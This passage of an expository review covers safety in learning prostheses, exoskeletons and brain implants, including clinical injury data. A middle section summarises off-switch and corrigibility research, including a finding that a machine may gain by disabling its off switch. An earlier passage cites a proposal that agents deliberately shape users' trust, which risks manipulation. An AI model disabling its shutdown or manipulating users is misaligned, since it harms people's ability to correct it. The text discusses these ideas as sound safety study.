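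The estimate therefore describes how someone behaves with a particular amount of help, which may differ from what they want. If a device treated a low weight on error as a request for more assistance, the extra help would lower the weight further, and the device would add still more. Hafs and colleagues did not let the software choose s, so their experiment didn't create this loop. They see assistance's effect on the weight as useful, because a therapist could change s to get a patient to work harder. They also point out that participants kept contributing when they could have left more to the robot.

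In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose that robots and other AI agents in general should model and deliberately influence a person's trust, expectations and satisfaction. They acknowledge that an agent able to influence someone for the better can manipulate them by the same means, but argue that ignoring this influence is more dangerous than modelling it, because nobody can then design safeguards against it.

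Tsoi and colleagues observe that people judge performance against what they expect, and may prefer a series of improving results to a declining one even if the total is the same. A prosthetic knee that learned from daily ratings might therefore score better by starting each morning badly and improving than by working well all day. No study has reported this in a prosthesis. Their experiment shows only that people rate a robot as more competent when they watch someone steer it well.

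The clearest example of a device changing its user's judgement comes from an implant that did not learn from its user, a deep brain stimulator, which sends electrical pulses into the brain to treat symptoms. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man whose stimulator relieved severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Reducing the stimulation ended the mania but left him bedridden, and his doctors found no setting that avoided both. They asked him to decide while the stimulator was off, when they considered him mentally competent. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

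The doctors had to decide whether to ask the patient with the stimulator on or off. They had a good reason to ask him with it off, but that state was not neutral either, because he then felt the full effects of the disease. A prosthetic knee has no comparable effect on mood, but someone who has worn a very supportive one for a month may answer differently than they would have on the first day, and whoever designs the tuning procedure decides when to ask.

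### Whose goals should rule?

The simplest policy is to follow what the wearer prefers now. Wearers can feel things that sensors miss, and they live with the result. Alili cites research that lists a lack of user input among the main reasons people abandon their prostheses. The strongest objection is that wearers cannot feel some harms as they develop. Emken's slow-forgetting robot made walking easier while it prevented learning. Uneven walking can damage health over many years, and the profiles wearers chose for the robotic knee did not make their steps measurably more even. The objection is weaker when the wearer has no lost movement to relearn, as with a prosthetic hand.

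A device could instead follow the wearer's considered preference, meaning what they want when they are rested, informed about the likely consequences and familiar with the alternatives. This would keep it from acting on a preference formed on a bad evening or in 45 seconds. But becoming familiar with a setting can itself change the preference, as the month with a supportive knee suggests, so there may be no neutral time to ask. Clinicians could also use this idea to overrule a wearer by claiming that the wearer would agree with them after more thought.

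Others would give priority to clinical goals, because a therapist may recognise a lack of progress that the patient can't feel. But clinical targets are also stand-ins for what matters. Normal knee motion is a standard target, yet none of the ten people who could choose their own profile kept it. Recovery is even harder to measure, and Reinkensmeyer says the field needs a quick signal of lasting improvement, like the breathing measurements researchers use for walking effort. He also estimates that only about 30% of patients get a clinically significant benefit from robotic rehabilitation. A device that always required maximum effort would make many of the others work harder every day for little benefit.

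The remaining option is for the wearer and clinician to negotiate a mix of goals. This has some precedent: Reinkensmeyer credits the stroke researcher Steven Wolf with building patient-chosen goals into large trials. The main problem is how to weight the goals, which Schäfer and colleagues say would remain an open question even if researchers could measure every relevant factor. Whoever chooses the weights can decide the outcome while appearing to compromise. For example, suppose setting A scores 9 for comfort and 3 for recovery, and setting B scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, at 6.5 to A's 6.0. If comfort counts for 60%, A scores higher, at 6.6 to B's 6.2.

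A device can avoid some of these trade-offs by using different settings for different activities. The woman with the leg exoskeleton could have an hour of training with little help, full assistance on the way to the shops, and a firm setting for the stairs. She would still have to decide how much of her day to spend on training. A therapist can tell her what she is likely to gain, but the decision should be hers because it is mainly about how she wants to live. The exoskeleton would have to keep her feedback from each activity separate. If it made each training hour easier because she was relieved when the last one ended, it would gradually undo her decision.

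## How can the device be kept safe when its wearer's signals are in doubt?

The woman with the leg exoskeleton can choose different settings for training, errands and stairs, but the device also needs a rule for when her intent is unclear. Suppose she is halfway up the stairs, and her tired muscles produce a signal that the decoder interprets as a request for an extra push. The exoskeleton could push at once, hold back, or ask her first.

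### Should the device obey a doubtful wearer?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed a simplified version of this choice. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims only to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or switching off, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better if, as far as the robot knows, the action could be either good or bad.

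Suppose the extra push helps with probability 0.8, which is worth +1, and harms with probability 0.2, which is worth −3. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the wearer judges correctly with probability q, then

value of acting unasked = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

value of asking = 0.8 × q − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 3 = 1.4q − 0.6

Asking a rested wearer who is right 95% of the time scores 0.73, far more than acting without asking, but asking a tired wearer who is right 55% of the time scores only 0.17. A device that simply maximises this score will stop asking once the wearer's accuracy falls below about 57%.

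Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose estimate of the benefit follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how closely the person's decisions follow the true benefit, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure, and less reason when the person overrules it almost at random. They give a toddler alone in a self-driving car as an example of someone who should not get an off switch, and add that the argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

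For a worn device, however, q depends on the decoder as well as on the wearer's judgement. An adult who always judges correctly but answers through a decoder that is right 55% of the time also has a q of 0.55. The EEG decoder in Haridharan's experiment was right less often than that while people were doing mental arithmetic. A device that followed the calculation would override a competent adult because its decoder was poor.

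The calculation also depends on the device's estimates. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) write in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* that designers can usually work out when a system should ask for input if they have a very good description of the user's behaviour. Such a description is hard to get for someone whose accuracy changes during the day. An overconfident device will also ask too rarely. Suppose it puts the chance of harm at 5% when it is really 20%. It will then ask only wearers who are right at least 86% of the time. If the wearer is right 80% of the time, the device will act without asking, and the true value of acting is 0.2, compared with 0.52 for asking.

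The device may be unsafe even if its wearer has perfect judgement. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. It proves that the machine may then gain by disabling its off switch, although the person is fully rational. A prosthetic knee and its wearer also have different information. The knee's sensors may pick up a slip that the wearer can't feel, while only the wearer knows that the socket hurts.

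Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove that if people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot that infers their preferences from those orders can do better than one that follows every order. The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys more often than it should, and blind obedience may be better. For example, a prosthetic knee whose model covers angles and timing, but not pain, could treat an order to shorten the stride as a mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience while their models are imperfect. This advice fits worn devices well because nobody yet has a good model of what a wearer wants on a staircase.

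### Making the stop command a fixed rule

A designer can avoid the calculation by separating the stop command from everything the device optimises. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this with a separate score for deferring to the person, weighted so heavily that no gain on the task can outweigh it. "Corrigible" here means open to correction and shutdown.

In a version of the example with just two terms, the device gets +w for waiting and −w for acting unasked, plus the benefit to the wearer, which lies between −3 and +1. The first term favors waiting by 2w, and the benefits can differ by at most 4, so any w above 2 makes the device wait. Its choice then no longer depends on how accurate it thinks the wearer is. With w = 4 and a tired wearer at q = 0.55, waiting scores 4.17 and acting scores −3.8.

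A worn device can follow a simple rule: when the wearer presses stop, a separate circuit takes control of the motors from the learned controller, regardless of what that controller has estimated. Engineers should also keep the stop command out of the teaching signal. Even without any goal of staying on, a decoder that learns the pattern for "stop" along with its other commands could let that pattern drift until it classifies "stop" as "walk". Engineers can still learn from stops by recording them and asking the wearer later what went wrong.

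In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) accept that a machine may sometimes be right to refuse an order, but note that machines are sometimes wrong, so people should not accept every refusal. The wearer's authority seems easier to defend for a stop command than for most orders, because the wearer bears the consequences whether the device stops or continues.

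However, Nayebi proves that a machine can accept every correction and still do more harm than good. To show that his design benefits the person overall, he needs two further assumptions. The first is that the person always presses stop when stopping is better, which a tired or distracted wearer may not do. The second is that switching the machine off is not, on average, harmful in itself. A prosthetic leg can violate this assumption, because the wearer could fall if it is switched off mid-step.

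### When stopping causes the fall

The off-switch game gives stopping a value of 0. If stopping the exoskeleton on the stairs instead has a value of −2, because the wearer may fall, asking the wearer is worth 2.6q − 2.2, where q is the probability that the wearer is right. Asking then beats acting without asking only if the wearer is right more than 92% of the time, up from 57%. A safer way of stopping therefore makes it less harmful to obey an unreliable wearer.

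Engineers face the same problem with humanoid robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid, unlike machines that stay safe without power, has to keep balancing after it stops. A software fault or sensor failure during the stop is thus a new hazard, and the time the robot needs to stop depends on where it is in a step. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore treats an emergency stop as a prepared manoeuvre that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a safe position. A monitor predicts whether the manoeuvre will work from the robot's current state.

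In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that estimates how likely a humanoid robot is to stop successfully and how close it is to falling. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable for the last several readings. Otherwise, its joints switch to damping, which slows their movement as it falls. In simulation, the stopping manoeuvre succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement.

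The stop fails much more often at hard moments than at easy ones, which the average doesn't show. In another simulated test, Long and colleagues ordered the stop near the riskiest point of each movement. The stop failed in 9 of 510 trials with movements that the monitor had scored as less dangerous, and in 45 of 50 trials with those it had scored as most dangerous. A controlled fall may be acceptable for a robot, but it could injure a person wearing an exoskeleton. The wearer may also grab a rail or tense up, which these simulations don't include.

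Some exoskeletons have no safe position to return to. *Bioinspired Postural Controllers for a Locked-Ankle Exoskeleton Targeting Complete SCI Users* describes one that balances people with complete spinal cord injuries. If it failed, the wearer would fall and could not use crutches to recover. The paper suggests duplicating critical parts so that the exoskeleton keeps working after a fault, or fitting an airbag. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* mentions another option, a "graceful collapse" that lowers the risk of injury when the power fails. The US list of exoskeleton risks cited in *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* gives both device stoppage and unintended movement as examples of the same hazard.

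The right response can also change within one step. *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis* (King, Eveld and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier treadmill tests in which people with above-knee amputations, wearing their usual unpowered knees, fell in 54% of 24 stumbles. People without amputations never fell in 190 stumbles, although they were walking faster. Some computer-controlled knees, including the C-Leg, stiffen when they detect a stumble. This helps stop the knee buckling when the foot lands, but it also prevents the wearer from bending the knee to lift the foot over the obstacle.

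The powered knee that King and colleagues tested had two fixed responses to a stumble. It could bend further to lift the foot over the obstacle, or help the wearer put the foot down quickly and clear the obstacle on the next step. After detecting a stumble, the controller measured the leg's movement for 20 milliseconds before selecting a response, and in most unclear cases it defaulted to putting the foot down. Three people tested the knee in a safety harness after one to three practice sessions of about two hours each. The knee no longer buckled, and two of the three recovered consistently better than with their own prosthetic knees, while the third improved less consistently. This is promising for such a small test. The device didn't have to learn anything for the responses to work, but the wearers did have to practice, which suggests that people should rehearse a safe state before they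 have to rely on it.

### Hard limits on force and speed

The simplest protection against a bad learned command is a limit that the learning software can't change. *Hybrid FES-robot cooperative control of ambulatory gait rehabilitation exoskeleton* describes several layers of protection in Kinesis, an exoskeleton that combines motors with electrical stimulation of the wearer's muscles. Mechanical stops keep the ankle and knee within their natural range. Software caps the motor's torque and the strength of the stimulation. If the knee passes a software limit on its position, the controller locks the motor and then returns the knee to a default position. A button physically disconnects the power. The researchers checked that each measure worked before testing the exoskeleton on people, but those checks don't show how many injuries the measures prevent.

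Limits matter more when the wearer can't feel an injury. *Development of VariLeg, an exoskeleton with variable stiffness actuation* notes that people with paraplegia typically can't feel pain or discomfort and so can't report it. The exoskeleton's designers listed possible faults, rated each for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and added protection in the software, electronics and mechanics.

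One fixed limit rarely suits a whole step. The powered knee in the stumble study resisted bending with 4.5 to 5 newton-metres per degree while the wearer stood on it, but only 1.2 just before the foot landed. A limit low enough for the landing would leave the wearer unsupported a moment later, so the controller has to know the phase of the step, and if it gets the phase wrong, it will apply the wrong limit. Limits also can't stop a harmful movement of ordinary size, such as a prosthetic hand opening gently and well within its range while holding a hot drink.

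### Limits on each update

A designer can also limit how much the device changes in each update. Campbell's classifier did this by making updates smaller as data accumulated, and directional forgetting restricts updates to the kinds of movement present in the new data. But small changes in the same direction add up. If each update can raise a hand's gain by 2%, fifty updates can raise it to 2.7 times its original value.

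A second limit, on how far the device can move in total from a version that the wearer or clinician has approved, would prevent this. In the earlier fatigue example, the hand lowered its gain from 20 to 15.4 in the evening, and a glass slipped the next morning. If the gain had to stay within 10% of its approved value of 20, it would stop at 18. The hand would hold the glass, but its grip the evening before would have been 17% too strong, because the update could no longer correct fully for fatigue.

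The same limit would get in the way after an abrupt change, such as a slipped electrode, when the device needs a large correction. The device's own labels are also least reliable then, so asking the wearer to start a calibration with known movements is safer than letting the device correct itself.

### Withholding low-confidence commands

A decoder normally picks a command for every signal, including signals that match nothing it has learned. In *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control*, Shinde, Shete and Mehendale (2026) added two checks to a classifier that recognized three gestures. The system ignored a signal if the classifier's highest probability was below a threshold, and then chose the gesture by majority vote over several recent signals. They tested it on recordings from 13 able-bodied people, each recorded on three separate days.

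| | Without the checks | With both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False movements | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| Changes of command per second | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Signals ignored | none | 18.4% |
| Typical delay | 0.60 seconds | 1.95 seconds |

The delay may be tolerable when picking up a cup, but it is longer than a whole stride at normal walking speed. The threshold also couldn't catch the 7.4% of all signals that were wrong with high confidence. The classifier's confidence was best at telling known gestures from rest, with an area under the curve of 0.84. This fell to 0.78 after an electrode had moved and to 0.74 with movements the classifier had never learned. Rescaling the probabilities reduced the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy from about 15 percentage points to 4. Shinde and colleagues say the results do not show clinical safety.

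Other studies found similar drawbacks. *A Study on Rejecting Non-Target and Misclassified Motions* compared three methods for a prosthetic hand controlled by touch sensors. The method that withheld the fewest intended movements still withheld 14.5% of them. *Big data in myoelectric control* found that an EMG classifier's confidence scores remained extremely high even when it was trained on many people, and that gestures outside its training could still trigger commands. The paper gives the example of a runner accidentally answering a phone call.

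The threshold should depend on what a mistake would cost. If a correct command is worth 1 and a wrong one costs h, acting beats doing nothing only when the probability of being right is above

h / (1 + h)

For the exoskeleton's push, with h = 3, the threshold is 75%. If a wrong push would do more harm, so that h = 19, the threshold is 95%. The review *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses* reports that researchers have identified a set of critical recognition errors that disturb walking stability. Knowing these errors would help designers decide where to set the highest thresholds.

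A device can gather more evidence when a signal is uncertain, instead of discarding it. Bryan, Martin and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic co-adaptive brain–computer interfacing*, built an EEG interface that tracks the probability of each possible intention and decides whether to act or wait for another reading. Suppose it estimates a 70% probability that the wearer wants to turn left. A reading that is three times as likely when the wearer wants to turn left as when they don't raises this to 87.5%, and a second such reading raises it to 95.5%. Successive readings, produced every half second, shared half their data, so the second would add less than this calculation suggests. Bryan and colleagues found that their method could adjust the balance between speed and accuracy to each person's signals.

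The device still has to do something while it waits. A prosthetic hand can usually keep its grip, although that would be wrong if the wearer were trying to let go of a hot pan, and a prosthetic leg can't pause partway through a step. The software should also leave signals the device didn't act on out of its training data, although this gives it less to learn from when the wearer's signals have changed most.

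### Testing an update before using it

The home speech implant kept a new decoder only if it did better on sentences held back from training. A prosthesis could also test a new decoder before letting it move the limb, by running it in the background while the current one controls the motors. This would show where the two disagree, but not which one is right. The wearer's signals would also be a response to the current decoder, so the new one would still need a test in live use.

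A short live test can find common failures but will usually miss rare ones. If a new hand decoder fails once in every 10 grips, it has a 12% chance of passing a test of 20 grips without a failure. If it fails once in 100 grips, the chance is 82%. The wearer would need about 300 grips without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Few wearers would agree to that every evening, so a home test would have to concentrate on the grips that could do most harm. The wearer could do the test sitting down with an unbreakable cup, but would then learn little about how the hand behaves with a raised arm or damp skin.

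Bryan and colleagues suggest a way for a device to learn from some mistaken commands without carrying them out. If a brain-controlled wheelchair's sensors detected that it was about to turn into a wall, the software could block the command and count it as an error. This works for walls because the system can recognise a collision in advance. It wouldn't work for a hand about to release a cup, unless the device could detect whether the wearer wanted to let go.

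### Returning to an earlier version

If an update turns out badly, the device can restore a saved version of its decoder. This is easy to build and understand, but the old decoder may no longer match the wearer's habits or the position of the electrodes. As Wilson's experiment showed, the most recent saved version isn't always the best one to restore.

A device should keep several versions of what it has learned, record the conditions in which each one worked, and let the wearer try a version in a safe place before depending on it. For a leg, that means sitting down or holding a rail. The device should never switch versions mid-step, because the wearer would have no warning that the same muscle signal now produced a different movement.

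### Fallback modes and frozen decoders

A fallback mode replaces the learned behaviour with something simpler. The mildest version stops the learning but keeps the current decoder, so the wearer notices no immediate change. In *Post-Adaptation Effects in a Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface Online Coadaptive Paradigm*, Cunha, Perdikis and colleagues (2021) tested whether people lose control when the decoder stops learning.

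Twenty able-bodied beginners played a game in which they imagined squeezing a lemon to make a hammer hit a cartoon ghost. For about 30 minutes, the software retrained its EEG classifier every ten trials, using data from the most recent 80 trials. It then froze the classifier for the last two runs, which took about 20 minutes together. Average accuracy was 60.6% before the freeze and 61.2% after it, not a significant difference. Satisfaction, sense of control and the main measures of how distinct the brain signals were also showed no significant change, apart from one borderline result that seemed to be due to a few people.

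This is mildly reassuring about a brief freeze, but the test could easily have missed a loss of control. Guessing alone could give an accuracy of up to about 58%, and seven of the 20 people didn't exceed that over the session, so they had little control to lose. The frozen runs always came last, so practice could have hidden a decline. Cunha and colleagues also note that brain signals change most between sessions, and that users need more than one session for real learning. The study can't show how a frozen decoder would work the next morning or a month later, or in people with paralysis. Willsey's frozen implant decoder failed within an hour, though the task was far more demanding.

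The classifier in the game had also learned from correct labels, because the software knew when each person was supposed to be imagining the movement. Freezing a decoder that has learned from its own mistakes would preserve those mistakes. Going back to too early a version can also hurt performance. When Cunha and colleagues applied the classifier from the first ten trials to the later recordings, it did significantly worse than the classifiers people had actually used.

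If the current decoder is in doubt, the device needs a fallback that doesn't depend on it. A prosthetic hand could offer only "open" and "close" at low speed, and a prosthetic knee could follow a fixed rule that the wearer has practised with. These modes make the device much less useful, and a detector with frequent false alarms would trigger them many times a day.

### Trying new settings safely

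The walking experiments described earlier used Bayesian optimisation to choose promising settings, including some with very uncertain effects. Safe Bayesian optimisation also predicts a safety measure, and tries a setting only if even a pessimistic prediction is acceptable. It begins with settings already known to be safe. Each trial then reduces the uncertainty about similar settings, so the permitted range can grow.

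Suppose a prosthetic leg must keep the toe at least 10 millimetres above the ground as it swings forward, and the pessimistic prediction is the expected clearance minus two standard deviations.

| Setting | Expected clearance | Standard deviation | Pessimistic prediction | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 mm | 2 mm | 12 mm | Yes |
| B | 18 mm | 6 mm | 6 mm | No |

The algorithm tries A first, although B probably gives more clearance. It may try B later if the result from A makes the prediction for B more certain. It may never find the best setting if getting there would require trying settings that look dangerous.

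The protection depends on how accurate the predictions are. Even if the model is right, a setting exactly at the limit has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Over thirty independent trials at the limit, the chance of at least one unsafe setting is about 50%, so a worn device needs a wider margin. The usual method also assumes that a setting's effect stays the same over time. If fatigue lowers the toe by 5 millimetres in the evening, setting A's pessimistic prediction should drop from 12 millimetres to 7, but the algorithm would still use 12.

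Safe Bayesian optimisation also needs a measure of safety that sensors can record before anyone gets hurt. Toe clearance may work for trips, but no sensor directly measures whether the wearer is about to lose confidence on a staircase. A fixed torque limit, like the one on Franks's exoskeleton, is a simpler safeguard. The earlier walking experiments did not test whether safe Bayesian optimisation would prevent falls.

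### A stop channel outside the decoder

A stop command that passes through the decoder may fail when the decoder does. It can also go off by mistake. An interface that makes eight decisions a second, like the one in the ghost game, makes about 460,000 in a 16-hour day. If one in 10,000 were a false "stop", the device would stop by mistake 46 times a day. Requiring a longer signal would reduce false stops but delay real ones.

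*A novel gesture interaction control method for rehabilitation lower extremity exoskeleton* (2025) describes an exoskeleton that the wearer can return to standing at any point in a walk with a hand gesture, or stop immediately with a separate emergency button. The gesture gives a more controlled stop but relies on software to recognise it, while the button is more dependable but may leave the wearer in an awkward position. A button that started a prepared stopping manoeuvre would combine these advantages, provided the manoeuvre didn't rely on the faulty decoder.

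Not every wearer can press a button. Someone with paralysis might use a switch operated by breath or eye movements, and the man with the speech implant already selected on-screen buttons by looking at them. Someone carrying shopping in both hands can't easily press a button either, so the position of the switch needs as much thought as its wiring. Reaching a button also takes time, and a fall may be over before the wearer presses it, so a button protects better against a device that gets worse over several hours than against a single bad step.

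### Which failures remain?

The safeguards cover different failures, and each leaves a gap.

| Failure | Safeguards that help | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, excessive movement | Limits on force and speed | Harmful movements of normal size |
| Unclear command | Withholding it, or gathering more evidence | Confident mistakes, and delay |
| One bad batch of training data | Update limits, testing | Rare failures that a short test misses |
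| Slow drift from a good version | Limit on total change, rollback | A wearer who has adapted to the drift |
| Dangerous trial setting | Safe Bayesian optimisation | Harm that the sensors don't measure |
| Fault during a step | Fallback mode designed for that phase | Moments when no safe stop exists |
| Decoder that misreads "stop" | Separate stop channel | A fall too quick for the wearer to react |

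None of these safeguards protects against a device that succeeds at the wrong goal. For example, Emken's slow-forgetting robot would have passed any test of accuracy while taking over the wearer's work.

A test can also miss a bias that it shares with the training data. A decoder trained to avoid triggering the brain's error responses will pass a test that counts those responses, even if some correct movements also trigger them. Only labels from another source can reveal this bias, such as those from a therapist who knows what the wearer is trying to do during a session.

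The safeguards also don't detect harm that develops over months without the wearer feeling it, such as joint damage from an uneven gait. A limit on each step's force won't catch it if every step is within the limit, and the device's score and the wearer's ratings may both stay the same until the damage is done. Software checks can't replace the regular examinations of the wearer's body needed to detect it.

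## What do injury reports and clinical studies show?

A medical examination can show that a wearer is injured, but not whether something the device learned caused the injury. To attribute harm or loss of function to co-adaptation, investigators have to trace it to an update. They need the device's state before and after the update, the data it learned from, and the signals it received when the problem occurred.

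If a prosthetic hand that updates itself during use drops a hot pan, an engineer can run the muscle signals from that moment through last week's decoder and today's. If last week's decoder classifies them as "close" and today's as "open", the updates are the likely cause. If both classify them as "open", a slipped electrode is more likely. Even then, the updates could have contributed, because the wearer may have changed how he tenses his muscles to suit the newer decoder.

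In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) propose records of this kind for implants, with start and stop dates and hours of use for every version of the hardware and software. They warn that without these records, investigators may blame the wrong version for an event that follows an update. A decoder that updates every ten seconds would go through 5,760 versions in a 16-hour day, so its records would need regular snapshots and a log of the data between them.

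### Seventeen reports about exoskeletons

The FDA's Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) page for powered exoskeletons counts reports of injuries and malfunctions. It lists two each for 2021 and 2022, one for 2023, and six each for 2024 and 2025, for a total of 17. One report can have several problem codes.

| Device problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| No identified problem with the device or its use | 7 |
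| Insufficient information | 4 |
| Retraction problem | 2 |
| Fire | 2 |
| Battery problem | 2 |
| Incorrect settings, mechanical problem, unexpected therapeutic result, instability, improper procedure, tipping over | 1 each |

Of the 17 reports, six list a bone fracture, two list a limb fracture and one lists a hip fracture. A single report can have more than one of these codes, so between six and nine of the reports involved a broken bone.

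None of the listed device codes mentions learning, adaptation or software, although the coding system does have a place for software faults. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted FDA reports into 27 broad categories of device problem, one of which covers both ordinary programs and AI systems. A decoder that had learned the wrong response would therefore fall into the same category as a programming bug. It would be reported there only if the person filing the report suspected the software, which is hard for a therapist who sees only a swollen knee.

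The rise from one report in 2023 to six in 2024 doesn't show that exoskeletons became more dangerous, because the FDA page doesn't give hours of use and some injuries may go unreported. Six reports would mean one per 10,000 hours if people used exoskeletons for 60,000 hours in 2024, but one per 100,000 if they used them for 600,000. Xing and colleagues point out that such databases can still reveal recurring problems worth investigating, and fractures are clearly one.

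The lack of reports about learning is weak evidence that learning is safe, because few of these devices seem to learn during use. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on medical AI, manufacturers generally lock AI-enabled devices before selling them. People also still set much by hand. With the Atalante, a self-balancing exoskeleton for rehabilitation clinics, the patient starts a movement by leaning, and an operator chooses how much of the work the motors do, according to *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* (Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues, 2026).

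### Three recalls

The recalls of powered exoskeletons don't suggest that learning was the cause either. A database from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) includes a 2017 recall of the ReWalk Personal 6.0, an exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injuries, after complaints of injury to the lower leg bones. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ReWalk* (2021) concerns two complaints that the battery pack caught fire while charging. The agency gave device design as the cause.

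The most recent of the three is closer to the failures that worry designers of learning devices. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025), the exoskeleton could lose its balance sideways and make the patient fall. The recall covered three units, in Pennsylvania and New York. The manufacturer, Wandercraft, promised more training and told certified operators to keep at least one hand on the handles throughout each session.

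The FDA recorded the cause as "use error", though it can revise that until the recall ends. This attributes the fault to the operator, even though the exoskeleton is meant to balance by itself. Such attributions could be even more misleading for a device that learns from its wearer. If a prosthetic knee learned to buckle from a tired wearer's signals, an investigator might blame the wearer for training it badly, even though the designer chose to let it learn from those signals.

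### How the bones broke

Individual cases give a better idea of what causes the fractures. *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (He, Eguren and colleagues, 2017) describes a report about a patient with a spinal cord injury who used the Rex exoskeleton in a supervised session. That evening, the patient noticed swelling in the ankles and knees, and X-rays later showed matching fractures in both legs. The manufacturer suggested three contributing factors: osteoporosis, a spasm that moved the joints out of alignment, and ankle braces that restricted movement.

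Other fractures happened within the first few sessions of using an exoskeleton. Mahon, Nolan and colleagues (2024) describe a 54-year-old man who broke both tibias in his first session, which ended after about 15 minutes because his knees had swollen severely. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, a participant broke both heel bones after two introductory sessions and one training session, despite careful screening.

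Gradual mislearning is unlikely to have caused such early injuries, because even a learning device would have had little data from the wearer. Fragile bones and poor alignment are more plausible causes. But the Rex case also shows the danger of a device learning from complaints during a session. The patient didn't notice the injury until hours later, so a device that learned this way would have recorded the session as a success.

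Lifeward (2026), which makes the ReWalk, reported that 3% of the devices prescribed since 2013 were associated with a leg fracture. It put the figure for 2020–2025 at 0.3% and found no fractures among 97 German users. The company attributes the drop to better design, training and patient selection.

The German result offers limited reassurance, because if each user had a 3% risk of fracture, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 97 people. The number of steps these users took also ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands a year. A rate per device gives each user equal weight, although one may have had a thousand times as many chances to be hurt as another.

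Controlled trials give a better picture because people with paralysis have many medical problems whether or not they use an exoskeleton. In the randomised trial *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, 15.4% of the 78 people in the exoskeleton group had a serious adverse event after randomisation, compared with 16.9% of the 83 people receiving standard care. Participants had 11 fractures over the whole study, nine of which were unrelated to the study. The other two were heel fractures that happened without a fall, while people were first standing and stepping in the exoskeleton. X-rays suggested that both heel bones might already have been broken, so the researchers added foot X-rays to the screening. They saw no more device-related fractures after that.

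A smaller trial, *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, compared a powered exoskeleton with unpowered leg braces over 100 sessions each. The researchers recorded 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces. Most were skin damage and pain, and many were not caused by either device. Both trials suggest that supervised exoskeleton walking adds little overall risk for carefully selected patients. They provide no evidence about a device that changes its own control rules at home.

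### What exoskeleton studies leave out

Many studies don't mention harms. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* found information on adverse effects in only 36 of 87 studies. An earlier review, *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, found that five of 15 articles didn't report whether any adverse effects had occurred. In *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, most of the 38 studies reported no serious harm from the device, but they monitored and reported adverse events in very different ways.

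A study may not mention harms because nobody was hurt, nobody checked, or an injury seemed too minor to include. He, Eguren and colleagues (2018) found in *Risk and adverse events related to lower-limb exoskeletons* that researchers often dismissed skin damage as incidental and that earlier work had not considered fractures a serious risk. Skin damage matters for co-adaptation because a sore patch can change how someone walks, and therefore what the device learns.

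Even careful studies are often too small to rule out substantial risks. Previnaire and colleagues examined 546 Atalante sessions with 33 patients and found one minor problem, in a man who had low blood pressure, fatigue and dizziness after three sessions. Wandercraft sponsored the study. One affected patient out of 33 is statistically compatible with a true risk as high as about 16%. Half the patients also had fewer than eight sessions.

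The best-documented falls with a software cause happened in an early test of an Ekso exoskeleton, in which an overhead tether caught the participants. Mechanical and software errors contributed to several of the falls, according to a 2017 review by He and colleagues. The company removed a feature that used crutch sensors to trigger steps because it malfunctioned so often.

Two other reviews describe what appears to be the same study, but their accounts differ. The 2015 review of walking speed attributes three falls by two participants to programming errors and more than ten falls by a third to faulty crutches. The review of 87 studies links programming errors to only one person's fall, which happened while they were standing up or sitting down. If reviews disagree about the causes of falls in a small, supervised study, a short injury report is unlikely to identify a harmful update made weeks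 earlier.

### Implants: surgery, hardware or decoder?

Implant researchers have followed their participants more closely. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 people with paralysis who had electrodes implanted between 2004 and 2021. Over a combined 12,203 days, they had 68 adverse events related to the device, or about two per person per year. Six were serious, but none caused death or permanent disability, and nobody needed the implant removed for safety reasons. About half of the 68 events involved irritation or other changes to the skin around the incision or the connector on the head.

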